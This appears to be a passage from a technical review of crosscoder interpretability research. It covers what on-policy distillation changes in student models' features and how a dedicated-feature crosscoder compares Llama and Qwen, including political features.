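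The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over competition benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) with 256 attempts per problem. The starting student scored 41.6%. "Recovered" is the student's gain divided by the gap between the teacher and the starting student. The last column counts the features that the teacher dominates, which are those where the teacher has more than half of the total decoder length.

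| Teacher | Trained student | Teacher's score | Recovered | Teacher-dominated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL (1.5B) | 56.6 | 60.5 | 80% | 0 |
| Skywork (7B) | 49.4 | 71.1 | 26% | 42 |
| R1-Distill (7B) | 43.5 | 62.0 | 9% | 30 |

### Why a joint activation cannot separate the two students

To find out whether distillation changed when the student uses a feature, we need a separate reading for the student before and after training. The joint activation doesn't provide this, and neither do the decoder lengths, because the two students' directions for a feature almost coincide.

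For a single feature, let $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_T$ be the activations of the starting student, the trained student and the teacher, and let $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_T$ be the encoder's weights for them. Before the threshold, the feature's value is

$$a=w_0\cdot x_0+w_1\cdot x_1+w_T\cdot x_T+b$$

One could try to read the starting student by leaving the trained student's input empty. This fails because training barely determines how the encoder divides its weights between the two students. To see why, take the sum of the student weights, $s=w_0+w_1$, and half their difference, $n=\frac{1}{2}(w_0-w_1)$. With $m$ for the mean of the two students' activations and $\delta=x_0-x_1$ for their difference, the students' part of the formula becomes

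$$w_0\cdot x_0+w_1\cdot x_1=s\cdot m+n\cdot\delta$$

The gradient for $s$ is proportional to $m$, and the gradient for $n$ is proportional to $\delta$. In the crosscoders that Yu and colleagues trained, $\delta$ was only 7% to 12% as long as $m$. Training therefore determines $s$ but leaves $n$ near its random starting value. Two independent random vectors of equal length give an $n$ about half as long as $s$. After training, the ratio of $n$'s length to $s$'s was still between 0.52 and 0.61.

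An example with one-number activations shows the consequence. Suppose the starting student's activation is 1.0 and the trained student's is 1.1, and consider two encoders with the same $s$:

| Weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ | Joint value | Starting student alone | Trained student alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 2.15 | 0.50 | 1.65 |

The joint values are almost equal, so training barely favors one encoder over the other. The activation rose by 10%, but the separate readings suggest that the feature lost almost two-thirds of its strength with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and that it more than tripled with weights of 0.5 and 1.5.

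The real crosscoders had this problem too. When only one student's input was filled, the random part of the reading was slightly larger than the part determined by training. Replacing one student's activation and leaving the other in place was no better, because the random part was then as large as the change being measured.

### The swap readout

The solution is to put the same student's activation $x$ in both student inputs and leave the teacher's activation in its own:

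$$a(x)=w_0\cdot x+w_1\cdot x+w_T\cdot x_T+b=s\cdot x+w_T\cdot x_T+b$$

The undetermined $n$ no longer appears. In the example, both encoders now give 2.0 for the starting student and 2.2 for the trained student, which is the correct 10% rise.

Yu and colleagues also prove that no other weighting of the two inputs would do. If the inputs have weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$, the student's part is

$$\lambda\,w_0\cdot x+\mu\,w_1\cdot x=\frac{\lambda+\mu}{2}\,s\cdot x+(\lambda-\mu)\,n\cdot x$$

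Removing $n$ requires $\lambda=\mu$. The reading should also equal the joint value when the two students are identical, which requires $\lambda+\mu=2$. Both weights must therefore be 1.

Before applying the crosscoder to a checkpoint, the researchers rescale the checkpoint's activations to the starting student's average length. The firing threshold is fixed, so a student with larger activations would otherwise seem to use more features. The method also works on checkpoints that were not used to train the crosscoder. In a later experiment, the crosscoder explained 75.6% of the activation variance of such a student, compared with 75.5% for the starting student.

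The teacher's term is the same for both checkpoints, so it cancels when we subtract one value of $a$ from the other, but it still affects whether the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires above 1, the teacher contributes 0.8, and training reduces the student's contribution from 1.0 to 0.4. The total falls from 1.8 to 1.2, so the feature fires both times even though the student's contribution has more than halved. Firing counts can therefore understate a change in the student. Repeating the readout with the teacher's input fixed at its average would show how often this happens.

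### Few changes in how often features fire

In all three settings, the trained student dominated no feature, and its decoder shares had the same distribution as the starting student's. Yu and colleagues then applied the swap readout to about 3 million tokens held out from the crosscoder's training and found no gained or lost features. Among frequently used features, 98.2% changed their firing rate by less than 20% with JustRL as the teacher, 99.6% with Skywork and 99.4% with R1-Distill-7B.

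These percentages cover the roughly 15,000 features per dictionary that fired at least 100 times across the two checkpoints combined. About 270 of these features still had larger changes under JustRL, about 60 under Skywork and about 90 under R1-Distill-7B.

The rule for a lost feature is also strict. A feature must fire at least 10 times before training and never afterwards. In the warm-up experiment described below, one feature fell from 16,493 firings to 1,092 but did not count as lost.

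A feature can also fire equally often but on different tokens. On average, 12% of the features active on a token before or after training were active in only one of the two checkpoints under JustRL, compared with 8% under the other two teachers. With about 50 features active per token, training replaces roughly three of them under JustRL and about two under the other teachers. A random change of the same size would also replace some features, so these figures would be more informative next to that baseline.

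The results are good evidence that these runs left the student's common features largely intact, but weaker evidence that no new features appeared, because BatchTopK favours shared features and the dictionary leaves about 18% of the students' activation variance unexplained. The study also has no positive control. None of its crosscoders found a new feature in any student, so we don't know whether this setup would detect one that training had added.

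### Changes around "Wait" and "So"

Yu and colleagues examined the features that changed most. They listed words at which reasoning often takes a turn, such as "Wait", "Hmm", "maybe" and "So", and called them decision tokens. They counted a feature as a decision-token feature if at least 6 of its 12 strongest activations were on these words. Only 0.4% of all features qualify, so a random set of 50 would contain 0.2 on average. The 50 most-changed features included six decision-token features under JustRL, two under Skywork and none under R1-Distill-7B.

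The teacher, JustRL, has the same width as the student and started as a copy of it, so the researchers could also apply the crosscoder to the teacher by placing its activation in all three inputs. The table shows how often four of the six features fired on the same text.

| Words on which the feature fires most strongly | Starting student | Trained student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 4,085 | 2,644 (−35%) | 2,713 (−34%) |
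| "So", "Therefore" | 26,007 | 17,033 (−35%) | 16,532 (−36%) |
| "So", "Therefore" (another feature) | 16,726 | 22,360 (+34%) | 22,928 (+37%) |
| "maybe", "perhaps" | 16,556 | 23,576 (+42%) | 25,191 (+52%) |

The trained student ended up close to the teacher on all four. The two features for "So" and "Therefore" moved in opposite directions, so the student did not simply become less responsive to these words. The counts come from fixed text, about two-thirds of it reasoning that R1 wrote, so they measure how the student represents "Wait" in its input, not how often it generates the word.

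Decision tokens account for only part of the change, since 44 of the 50 features that changed most under JustRL are unrelated to them. But decision tokens were overrepresented by a factor of four to seven among the 5% of steps where JustRL or Skywork changed the student's next-token probabilities most. The gap between the teacher's and the starting student's probabilities at these steps was also 3.0 to 3.6 times the average for JustRL and 1.5 to 1.7 times the average for R1-Distill-7B.

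Two behavioural studies of the same student found a similar result. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of each model's next-token probabilities, which is high where many continuations are plausible. With JustRL as the teacher, the student's entropy increasingly rose and fell at the same positions as the teacher's as its accuracy improved. With R1-Distill-7B, the student's entropy pattern already matched the teacher's well at the start and soon stopped getting closer. Yang and colleagues also gave one teacher the entropy pattern of a more successful teacher while keeping its own ranking of candidate tokens, and this change was enough to improve the student.

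*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) examined where each teacher's training signal is strongest. For JustRL and another teacher trained with reinforcement learning, the signal tended to be strongest at the start of sentences and on steps that manage the reasoning. For larger teachers from the student's own pipeline, it was more often strongest on technical content, such as digits and recalled mathematical facts. This fits the finding that no decision-token features were among those that changed most under R1-Distill-7B.

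### Whether the teacher's own features stay behind

Yu and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation passes on none of the teacher's own features. They base this on the 42 features that Skywork dominates and the 30 that R1-Distill-7B dominates. The student's average decoder share on these features was 0.19 both before and after training, and no individual share changed by more than 0.015.

But distillation worked least well in these two runs. The student recovered only 26% of the teacher's advantage from Skywork and 9% from R1-Distill-7B, compared with 80% from JustRL, which had no features of its own to pass on. In the R1-Distill-7B run, the student's next-token probabilities moved by an average KL divergence of 0.008, about a tenth of the 0.085 under JustRL. A student that changes so little is unlikely to acquire new features, even if the method can transfer them. The Skywork run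 is more informative, because the student gained 7.8 percentage points without taking on any of the 42 features.

The features themselves further weaken the test. The researchers' examples respond to titles of films and books, religious texts, dates of web posts, place names and the ends of LaTeX environments. Training on mathematics problems gives a student little reason to learn most of these. One exception is a feature of R1-Distill-7B that responds to spaces and symbols in formulas.

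Most of these features are also not strictly exclusive to the teacher. If each student's share averages 0.19, the teacher's averages 0.62, so the student's directions were already almost a third as long as the teacher's. Minder and colleagues' formula would give a $\Delta$ of about 0.85, below their cut-off of 0.9 for an exclusive feature, though they measure length differently. The student may have had weak versions of many of these features from the start.

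Earlier work suggests why R1-Distill-7B teaches R1-Distill-1.5B so little. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual direction by using JustRL as the student. They distilled it once from R1-Distill-1.5B, the model it was trained from, and once from R1-Distill-7B. Both runs lowered its accuracy to about the same level, even though R1-Distill-7B scores slightly higher than JustRL. Li and colleagues infer that the two teachers have nearly identical next-token probabilities on the student's text. If so, R1-Distill-7B has little to teach R1-Distill-1.5B through on-policy distillation, despite its much higher score.

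Hong and colleagues offer a further explanation, which concerns how the signals from different positions combine. Each position in the student's text produces a gradient $g$, the change in the weights that would bring the student closer to the teacher there. They measure how well these gradients agree with the ratio

$$C=\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the gradients are the same and 0 if they cancel out. The size of the update also depends on how strongly the student's weights respond to the signal at each position. A teacher can therefore differ greatly from the student and still change the student's weights very little. In that case, the teacher's features would fail to transfer because the update was too weak, which wouldn't show that on-policy distillation can never transfer features.

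### A warm-up on 704 of the teacher's solutions

Developers often fine-tune a student on some of the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation. Yu and colleagues tested whether this warm-up adds the features that on-policy distillation does not. They followed the recipe in *Simple-OPD* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model further trained with reinforcement learning as the teacher. The warm-up was the fine-tuning on 704 solutions described earlier. The table gives average accuracy on the same three benchmarks, this time with eight attempts per problem.

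| Model | Accuracy (%) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 9.7 | |
| Warm-up only | 18.9 | 35% |
| On-policy distillation only | 17.6 | 30% |
| Warm-up, then on-policy distillation | 22.0 | 46% |
| Teacher | 36.3 | |

The warm-up alone did about as well as a full on-policy run over 17,000 problems. Separately, the two methods gained 9.2 and 7.9 points, which add up to 17.1. Together they gained only 12.3, so the model may learn some of the same things from both.

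The warm-up did not seem to add features either, unlike the fine-tuning that Shi and colleagues studied. In a crosscoder comparing the student before and after it, every feature had a relative decoder norm close to 0.5. Before the warm-up, 24 features strongly favoured the teacher, with a relative norm above 0.8, and 25 did afterwards.

The researchers then compared how the two methods changed firing rates. For 8,524 frequent features, they put the logarithmic change after on-policy distillation in a vector $o$ and the change after the warm-up in a vector $v$. The slope of the best line through the origin is

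$$\beta=\frac{v\cdot o}{o\cdot o}=0.46$$

The warm-up therefore moved the features about half as far as on-policy distillation did, measured along the direction of on-policy distillation. The warm-up also raised 88% of the 50 features that on-policy distillation raised most, and lowered 92% of the 50 that on-policy distillation lowered most.

Both vectors measure change from the same starting student, so errors in that student's firing rates could make them look more alike than they are. To check this, the researchers measured the two changes on separate texts and got a slope of 0.39. When they rotated the warm-up's change in a random direction, the slope was −0.03. The similarity is therefore unlikely to be an artefact.

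The remainder of the warm-up's change outside this direction, $v-\beta o$, accounts for 56% of the squared length of $v$, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.66 between the two changes. These figures exclude the feature that fires on a garbled character in web text, which fell from 16,493 firings to 1,092. Including it raises the share to 77%. Much of the remainder survived later on-policy distillation, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across features.

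Some of the remaining features relate to the format of a conversation. One that fires at the end of the user's turn became 20% more active after the warm-up but 2% less active after on-policy distillation alone. A feature that fires on the instruction to put the answer in a box became 8% more active after the warm-up but 16% less active after on-policy distillation alone. Other remaining features relate to mathematical notation or the style of reasoning, such as laying out a plan before starting.

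The format features suggest that part of the benefit may come from the student learning to finish its answers properly, as well as learning to reason better. The student starts as a base model, every warm-up example ends with a boxed answer, and the evaluation marks unfinished or ungradable answers as wrong.

Format is probably not the whole explanation, though. Wu and colleagues found that a warm-up on solutions by the student's own teacher helped, while solutions by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, left the student close to its original accuracy. The teacher's incorrect solutions worked about as well as its correct ones. They conclude that the warm-up mainly conveys the teacher's way of reasoning, which is consistent with a change in how the student uses existing features.

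### Transplanting the warm-up's change

To test whether these feature changes cause the improvement, Yu and colleagues added them to a student that had not had the warm-up. As this student writes, the starting student, the warmed-up student and the teacher all read the text so far. The swap readout gives the feature activations of the starting and warmed-up students at each token, and the decoder turns the difference into a change in activation:

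$$\Delta x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,(f_{\mathrm{warm}}-f_{\mathrm{start}})$$

After rescaling, the researchers added $\Delta x$ to the middle layer of the student trained only with on-policy distillation and subtracted it from the student trained with both. As a control, they shuffled the changes among the features before decoding. The table shows accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals for the difference from the unmodified student.

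| Student and intervention | Unmodified | Real change | Shuffled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy only, change added | 18.6 | 21.3 (+0.5 to +6.0) | 15.9 (−5.4 to +0.3) |
| Warm-up and on-policy, change subtracted | 21.9 | 19.2 (−5.3 to −0.4) | 23.4 (−0.8 to +4.1) |

Adding the real change raised accuracy by 2.7 points, almost to the warmed-up student's level, and subtracting it from the warmed-up student removed most of the benefit. The shuffled changes had neither effect. This is the study's best evidence that the particular features matter, especially because the intervention worked in both directions.

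The size of the effect is very uncertain. The benchmarks contain only 100 problems in total, and the interval for the gain runs from 0.5 to 6 points. Nearly all of the gain came from AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 37.8% to 45.6%. Accuracy rose by less than a point on AIME 2024 and fell slightly on AIME 2025. The intervals also cover only the choice of problems, not the variation between training runs. The shuffled control was somewhat weaker than the real change (4.5% of the activation's length compared with 6.2%) and used a single random shuffle.

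The intervention leaves the student's weights unchanged but gives the student information that another network computes at every token. It shows that adding the difference at the middle layer can provide much of the warm-up's benefit, but not that the student could produce this difference itself. Adding the raw difference between the two students' activations, without the crosscoder, would show how much of the benefit the dictionary fails to capture.

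### More reliable answers or a wider range

If on-policy distillation only changes how a student uses its features, we might expect the student to solve familiar kinds of problems more reliably without solving many new ones. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the student solves a problem with probability $r$ on each attempt, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-r)^k$.

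*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured pass@k for eight student-teacher pairs. Accuracy on a single attempt rose in every pair, but with 1,024 attempts, accuracy on mathematics fell in three of four pairs, all of which Yu and colleagues also studied. It fell from 87.5% to 85.0% with JustRL, from 87.5% to 83.5% with Skywork, and from 73.3% to 65.4% with the Qwen3 pair from the warm-up experiment.

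Single-attempt accuracy can rise while pass@1024 falls because the two measures are sensitive to changes on different problems. Raising the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.3 to 0.5 improves single-attempt accuracy a lot but leaves pass@1024 at almost 1. If the chance for a harder problem falls from 0.002 to 0.0005, single-attempt accuracy barely changes, but pass@1024 drops from 0.87 to 0.40.

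Yu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that on-policy distillation does not expand what a student can do, but that is true only for the three mathematics pairs. With a teacher that had learned programming through reinforcement learning, the student's accuracy at the largest number of attempts rose from 52.3% to 70.1%, and accuracy also rose on factual questions. Yu and colleagues looked for new features only in students trained on mathematics, so it would be useful to look for them in these other settings.

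### Whether the teacher is needed at all

*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) questions whether the student learns from the teacher. Ding and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own text and replaced the teacher's signal with a fixed penalty on the 20% of tokens the student had given the lowest probability. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved about as much as with a teacher. A version with larger penalties where the student was more uncertain reached 50.0%, compared with 35.1% for on-policy distillation.

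This seems to conflict with the finding that features moved towards JustRL's firing rates. But JustRL is the same student improved by reinforcement learning, so a student that improved without a teacher might move in the same direction. One could test this by training R1-Distill-1.5B with the fixed penalty and reading it through the existing JustRL crosscoder, since the swap readout works on new checkpoints.

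In other experiments, the choice of teacher did matter. Yang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B with each of two teachers, JustRL and R1-Distill-7B. When the training set was 7,000 problems that both teachers had failed to solve in a single attempt, the student gained 6.1 points with JustRL and nothing with R1-Distill-7B. When it was 7,000 problems that both had solved, the student gained 4.4 points with JustRL and lost 0.6 with R1-Distill-7B. If suppressing unlikely tokens were all that mattered, the two teachers should have had more similar effects. The student seems to learn something other than correct answers from its teacher, which is consistent with the changes around decision tokens.

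### New skills without new facts

The loss function gives another reason to expect on-policy distillation to work mainly with what the student already does. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, a training step pushes the student's logit for token $v$ by an amount proportional to

$$q(v)\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)-\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\right]$$

The factor $q(v)$ makes the push very small for a token to which the student gives a low probability. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.999 while the student gives it 0.001. The push towards the correct answer is about 0.014. With the forward divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, the push is $p(v)-q(v)$, or 0.998, about 70 times as large. In the runs by Yu and colleagues, tokens outside the student's 16 most probable got no direct push.

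Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested how this affects learning. Their invented facts were random tables that map pairs of digits to a digit, so a student could not work out a missing entry from the others. The skill was to combine known facts in a branching calculation, where the student must keep one intermediate result while it computes another. At the start, the students knew some of the tables and could do simple chained calculations, but almost always failed at branching ones.

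Averaged over four models, students of a teacher with the branching skill solved 79.1% of calculations with unfamiliar branching structures. A control group, whose teacher was an unchanged copy of the starting student, solved 0.7%. Students of a teacher that knew extra tables correctly answered 13.1% of questions about them. Switching to the forward divergence while still training on the student's own text raised that score from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma 2 2B. The failure to learn facts therefore comes largely from the direction of the divergence, not from training on the student's own text.

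Experiments on real questions gave a similar but weaker result. After on-policy distillation, the student's accuracy on facts from 2026 was 9.6%, close to its starting level of 11.3%, although the teacher scored 84.6%. Distillation from a different teacher raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 17.4% to 23.9%, or 13 more correct answers out of 201.

The poor transfer of facts fits the claim that students mostly reuse features they already have. The branching skill is harder to reconcile with that claim, because a rise from below 1% to 79% looks like a new ability. The student might be combining existing features in a new way, or it might need new ones, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. The layer where the crosscoder is trained also matters. Tang and Yang found that training Qwen3-4B on facts changed the last layers most, while training it on the skill changed layers 3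 and 11 most. A crosscoder at the middle layer, like those of Yu and colleagues, could detect effects of the earlier changes but would miss anything that first appears in later layers.

A three-model crosscoder on the branching experiment would test feature transfer much better than the Skywork and R1-Distill-7B runs did, because the teacher has a skill that the starting student lacks, distillation transfers it, and all three models have the same width. If the teacher had features specific to branching, their decoder shares would show whether the trained student had acquired them.

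## Comparing models with different architectures

Yu and colleagues compared teachers and students that sometimes differed in width but all belonged to the Qwen family and split text into the same tokens. A teacher can also come from a different family than its student, with a different tokenizer, number of layers and overall design. To compare the two, a researcher has to decide which tokens and layers to pair. The differences in design may also produce exclusive features that have nothing to do with what the student learned.

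Jiralerspong and Bricken describe their February 2026 study as the first crosscoder comparison across architectures. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and then OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled model.

### Matching tokens

A crosscoder needs pairs of activations that belong to the same piece of text. Two models with different tokenizers may split that text differently. For example, one tokenizer may encode "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote an algorithm that steps through both token sequences together. If the next token in each sequence covers the same text, the algorithm pairs their activations. If not, it adds tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each side. In this example, it pairs the activation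 at "1989" with the one at "9", because the second model has not processed the whole number until that token, and it leaves the activation at "198" unused.

When the algorithm reaches a passage it can't match, it keeps the pairs made so far and drops the rest of the text. This happened in fewer than 1% of 1,000 sample texts for each pair of models. Of the 17 failures, 14 were chat conversations, and the most common causes were emoji and unusual quotation marks.

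The algorithm also skips special tokens, which may cause a more serious loss. Many of Gemma's chat-only features fired mainly on these tokens, so skipping them could hide a similar group of features in a student model.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended the algorithm to four models at once, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. A window closes only where all four tokenizers end a token at the same place, so adding models tends to make windows longer and leave fewer usable positions. Adding the starting student to a comparison of a teacher and its trained student should not have this effect, because the two students normally share a tokenizer.

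### Matching layers

Layers can't be matched by spelling, as tokens can, so researchers mostly match them by depth. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the middle layers, which for their second pair were layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B and layer 16 of the DeepSeek student. Ognev and colleagues read their four models at about 85% of their depth. They found that the same method gave different cross-model reconstruction at mid depth, and they acknowledge that they fixed the depth without tuning it.

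Another approach chooses layers by what they represent. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares diffusion language models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. For a given attribute, such as sentiment, it ranks each model's features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. It then picks the layer where the top 50 features have the highest average $d$. This works for an attribute chosen in advance, but it doesn't help an auditor looking for unknown differences, and different attributes may lead to different layers.

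A crosscoder that covers several layers of each model avoids the choice, but its decoder lengths are easy to misread. As Lindsey and colleagues discuss on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a feature can stay in the residual stream after a layer has computed it. Suppose layer 5 writes a concept into the stream and no later layer changes it. The activations at layers 5 to 20 then all contain the concept, so the crosscoder learns a direction of similar length for each of these 16 layers, although only layer 5 produced the concept. Decoder lengths show where a concept is present, but can greatly overstate how many layers produce it. Measuring what each layer adds to the stream would be a better way to tell which layers do.

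If the crosscoder uses only one layer from each model, a feature that the student computes slightly later than the teacher can wrongly appear to be missing from the student. Repeating the comparison with neighbouring layers of the student would catch this.

### Reserving slots for each model

An ordinary crosscoder seldom makes a feature fully exclusive. When feature $i$ fires, model B's reconstruction error gives the feature's direction in B a gradient of

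$$-2f_i\,(x^B-\hat{x}^B)$$

If the error tends to point the same way whenever the feature fires, training lengthens the feature's direction in B to reduce that error. In the ordinary crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen, the 500 features weighted most towards Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, and the 500 weighted most towards Qwen averaged 0.83. At these averages, the direction in the other model is about an eighth as long for the Llama features and about a fifth as long for the Qwen features.

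Their alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), settles in advance which features can belong to which model. It divides the dictionary into features for model A ($I_A$), features for model B ($I_B$) and shared features ($I_S$). Each model's encoder and decoder connect only to its own features and the shared ones:

$$L=\Big\|x^A-\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|x^B-\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}f_i\,d_i^B\Big\|^2+\alpha L_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

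The last term, with $\alpha=0.03$, revives features that have stopped firing by training them on the remaining error. A feature in $I_A$ has no direction in B and does not take B's activation as input, so it gets no gradient from B's error. It can lower the main loss only by helping to reconstruct A, so that loss no longer pushes it to represent something the two models share.

However, this design makes two common measurements uninformative. The relative decoder norm of an exclusive feature is 0 or 1 by construction, so it is no longer evidence of a difference between the models. The number of exclusive features is also a setting, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ. The main runs reserved 5% of the 131,072 features, about 6,550, for each model, and would have reserved as many if the two models had been identical.

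Before looking at the exclusive features, Jiralerspong and Bricken checked that the shared features corresponded across the two models. They took three directions that make Llama act evil, act sycophantic or hallucinate. For each direction, they found the ten shared features with the most similar Llama directions, then averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average produced much the same behaviour as in Llama. No single feature closely matched any of the three directions (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the transfer relied on several features at once. This is good evidence that the shared features correspond, though it comes from only three broad behaviours.

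### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true list of differences between two real models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the DFC on their artificial data, in which each model had 51 of the 2,048 concepts (2.5%) that the other lacked. They counted a concept as found if one of the crosscoder's directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that concept.

Over five random starts, the DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer slots than there were concepts, which is probably normal for real models. But it also tended to produce more false exclusives, some of which represented concepts that both models had, while others matched no concept.

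Jiralerspong and Bricken think this trade-off suits a safety audit, since later tests can remove a feature wrongly labeled exclusive but can't recover one that the dictionary never learned. That is reasonable if the tests are reliable and the list of exclusive features is short enough to test. The artificial data are also an easier case than real models, because each exclusive concept is completely absent from the other model. Real models may share a concept weakly or use it on different tokens, and it's less clear what a DFC does in those cases.

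### The exclusivity score

Latent Scaling requires models with the same coordinates, so it cannot check exclusive features here. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead learn a map between the models' activations, $T(x)=Wx+b$, without using the crosscoder, and apply it to a feature's direction. They then steer the original model with the original direction and the other model with the mapped one, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. A score of 5 means the behaviour did not transfer.

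The test covered only features that fire, have a description that predicts where they fire, and steer the original model in a recognisable direction. Among these, exclusive features from the DFC scored 5 more often than those from the ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored only 1. The comparison put the DFC at a disadvantage, because its features were picked at random from its exclusive slots, while the ordinary crosscoder's were its 500 most extreme for each model.

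A high score can also come from a bad map. In one published example with the maximum score, the feature makes Llama write about floating islands and floating restaurants. With the mapped direction, Qwen repeats phrases such as "the user is the user". The judge correctly rated these effects as completely different, but the difference probably comes from a bad map rather than from Qwen having no representation of floating islands.

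The formula for the mapped direction may contribute to such failures. If steering adds $d$ to an activation $x$, the corresponding change in the other model is

$$T(x+d)-T(x)=Wd$$

The constant $b$ cancels when a direction is mapped, but the appendix gives the mapped direction as $Wd+b$, which would add the same vector to every feature. In three of the five published examples, Qwen drifts into repetitive text about "the user", although the features concern floating islands, dialogue patterns and legal language. A common offset could cause this, but strong steering often produces repetitive text anyway. Rerunning the test without $b$ would show whether the offset is the cause.

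Ognev and colleagues rebuilt the activations of each of their four models from the feature activations of each of the others. In all twelve combinations, this worked better than the best affine map (a linear map plus a constant) between the raw activations. So even if a correct affine map fails to carry a feature from one model to another, a sparse dictionary might still find its counterpart.

### Political features in Llama and Qwen

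The best-known result of the Llama–Qwen comparison is a feature in Qwen's exclusive slots that Jiralerspong and Bricken call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. When asked about the significance of 4 June 1989, the unsteered model declined to answer. Suppressing the feature led the model to describe the protests in Tiananmen Square and the military's response, while amplifying it led the model to present the government's actions as an effort to maintain social stability.

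The feature's name comes from these effects. Its automatic description, based on the text that activates it most, mentions human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists in China. So the feature responds to sensitive subjects and influences how Qwen treats them.

One feature in Llama's exclusive slots represented American exceptionalism. Amplifying it made the model assert US superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect. Other Qwen features concerned Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's lending to developing countries. All five features had the maximum exclusivity score. Across 30 prompts each, the two main features changed the political content of their own model's answers but had almost no effect in the other model. Testing them in the other model presumably relied on the same map as the exclusivity score, since an exclusive feature has no direction of its own there.

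The paper counts runs in two ways, which makes it easy to misread how reliably the method finds these features. It reports that American exceptionalism appeared in two of three runs in one passage and in four of five in another. Both are right, because the first count covers three random starts with 5% of the dictionary for each model, and the second adds one run with 1% and one with 3%. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post by the same two researchers, gives only the totals out of five. The table separates the three 5% runs from the other two.

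| Feature | Ordinary crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% (three runs) | All DFC runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | no | yes | yes | 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending | no | no | yes | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | no | no | no | 2 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | no | no | no | 2 | 2 of 5 |
| South China Sea | no | no | no | 1 | 1 of 5 |

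(The paper's appendix on computing resources mentions only five crosscoders in all, but these results and the second pair of models require at least seven.)

More exclusive slots seem to help with the narrower features. If the 1% and 3% runs had each had an independent two-thirds chance of finding each of the Hong Kong and Taiwan features, the probability of both runs missing both features would have been $(1/3)^4$, or about 1%. But the two-thirds is an estimate from three runs.

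The totals also depend on a loose definition of what counts as the same feature. In one run, the "CCP alignment" feature responds to Chinese dissidents, Tibet and Taiwan. In another, it responds to communist governments, including North Korea's. The ordinary crosscoder had a similar feature for authoritarian regimes, but about 1,900 features ranked as more exclusive, so an auditor reading only the top of the list would have missed it. The subject on which Qwen and Llama differ is fairly consistent across runs, but the individual features vary more.

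### Mirror features and other false exclusives

The political features are a tiny part of what the DFC flagged. More than 9,000 of the exclusive features in the two models fired regularly and had a description that predicted where they fired. Claude selected 602 of these as potentially important, and most of the 602 concerned ordinary safety subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most exclusive features do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests.

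The screen can also miss features that matter for distillation, because the instructions told Claude to flag features related to harm, such as discrimination, deception or censorship. Claude would not have flagged a feature for checking one's own reasoning, even if it were the main thing a student had learned from its teacher.

Many of the selected features came in pairs. Qwen and Llama each had exclusive features for hacking instructions, explicit sexual content and attempts to get around a model's safety training, yet both models refuse such requests in similar ways. These pairs resemble the mirror features seen between base models and their fine-tuned versions.

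A DFC doesn't prevent mirror features, because two exclusive features can still replace a shared one when the models use a concept on different tokens. If a DFC has more exclusive slots than there are real differences, it will also fill the spare slots with features that aren't real differences.

Mirror features should be easy to detect, however. Each exclusive feature in a DFC gets its activation from one model alone, and both models process the same aligned text, so one can correlate the activations of every feature exclusive to A with those of every feature exclusive to B without any map between the models. A strong correlation would indicate a probable mirror pair. The five political features passed a weaker version of this test, because Jiralerspong and Bricken found no Llama-exclusive feature for Chinese government narratives and no Qwen-exclusive feature for American exceptionalism.

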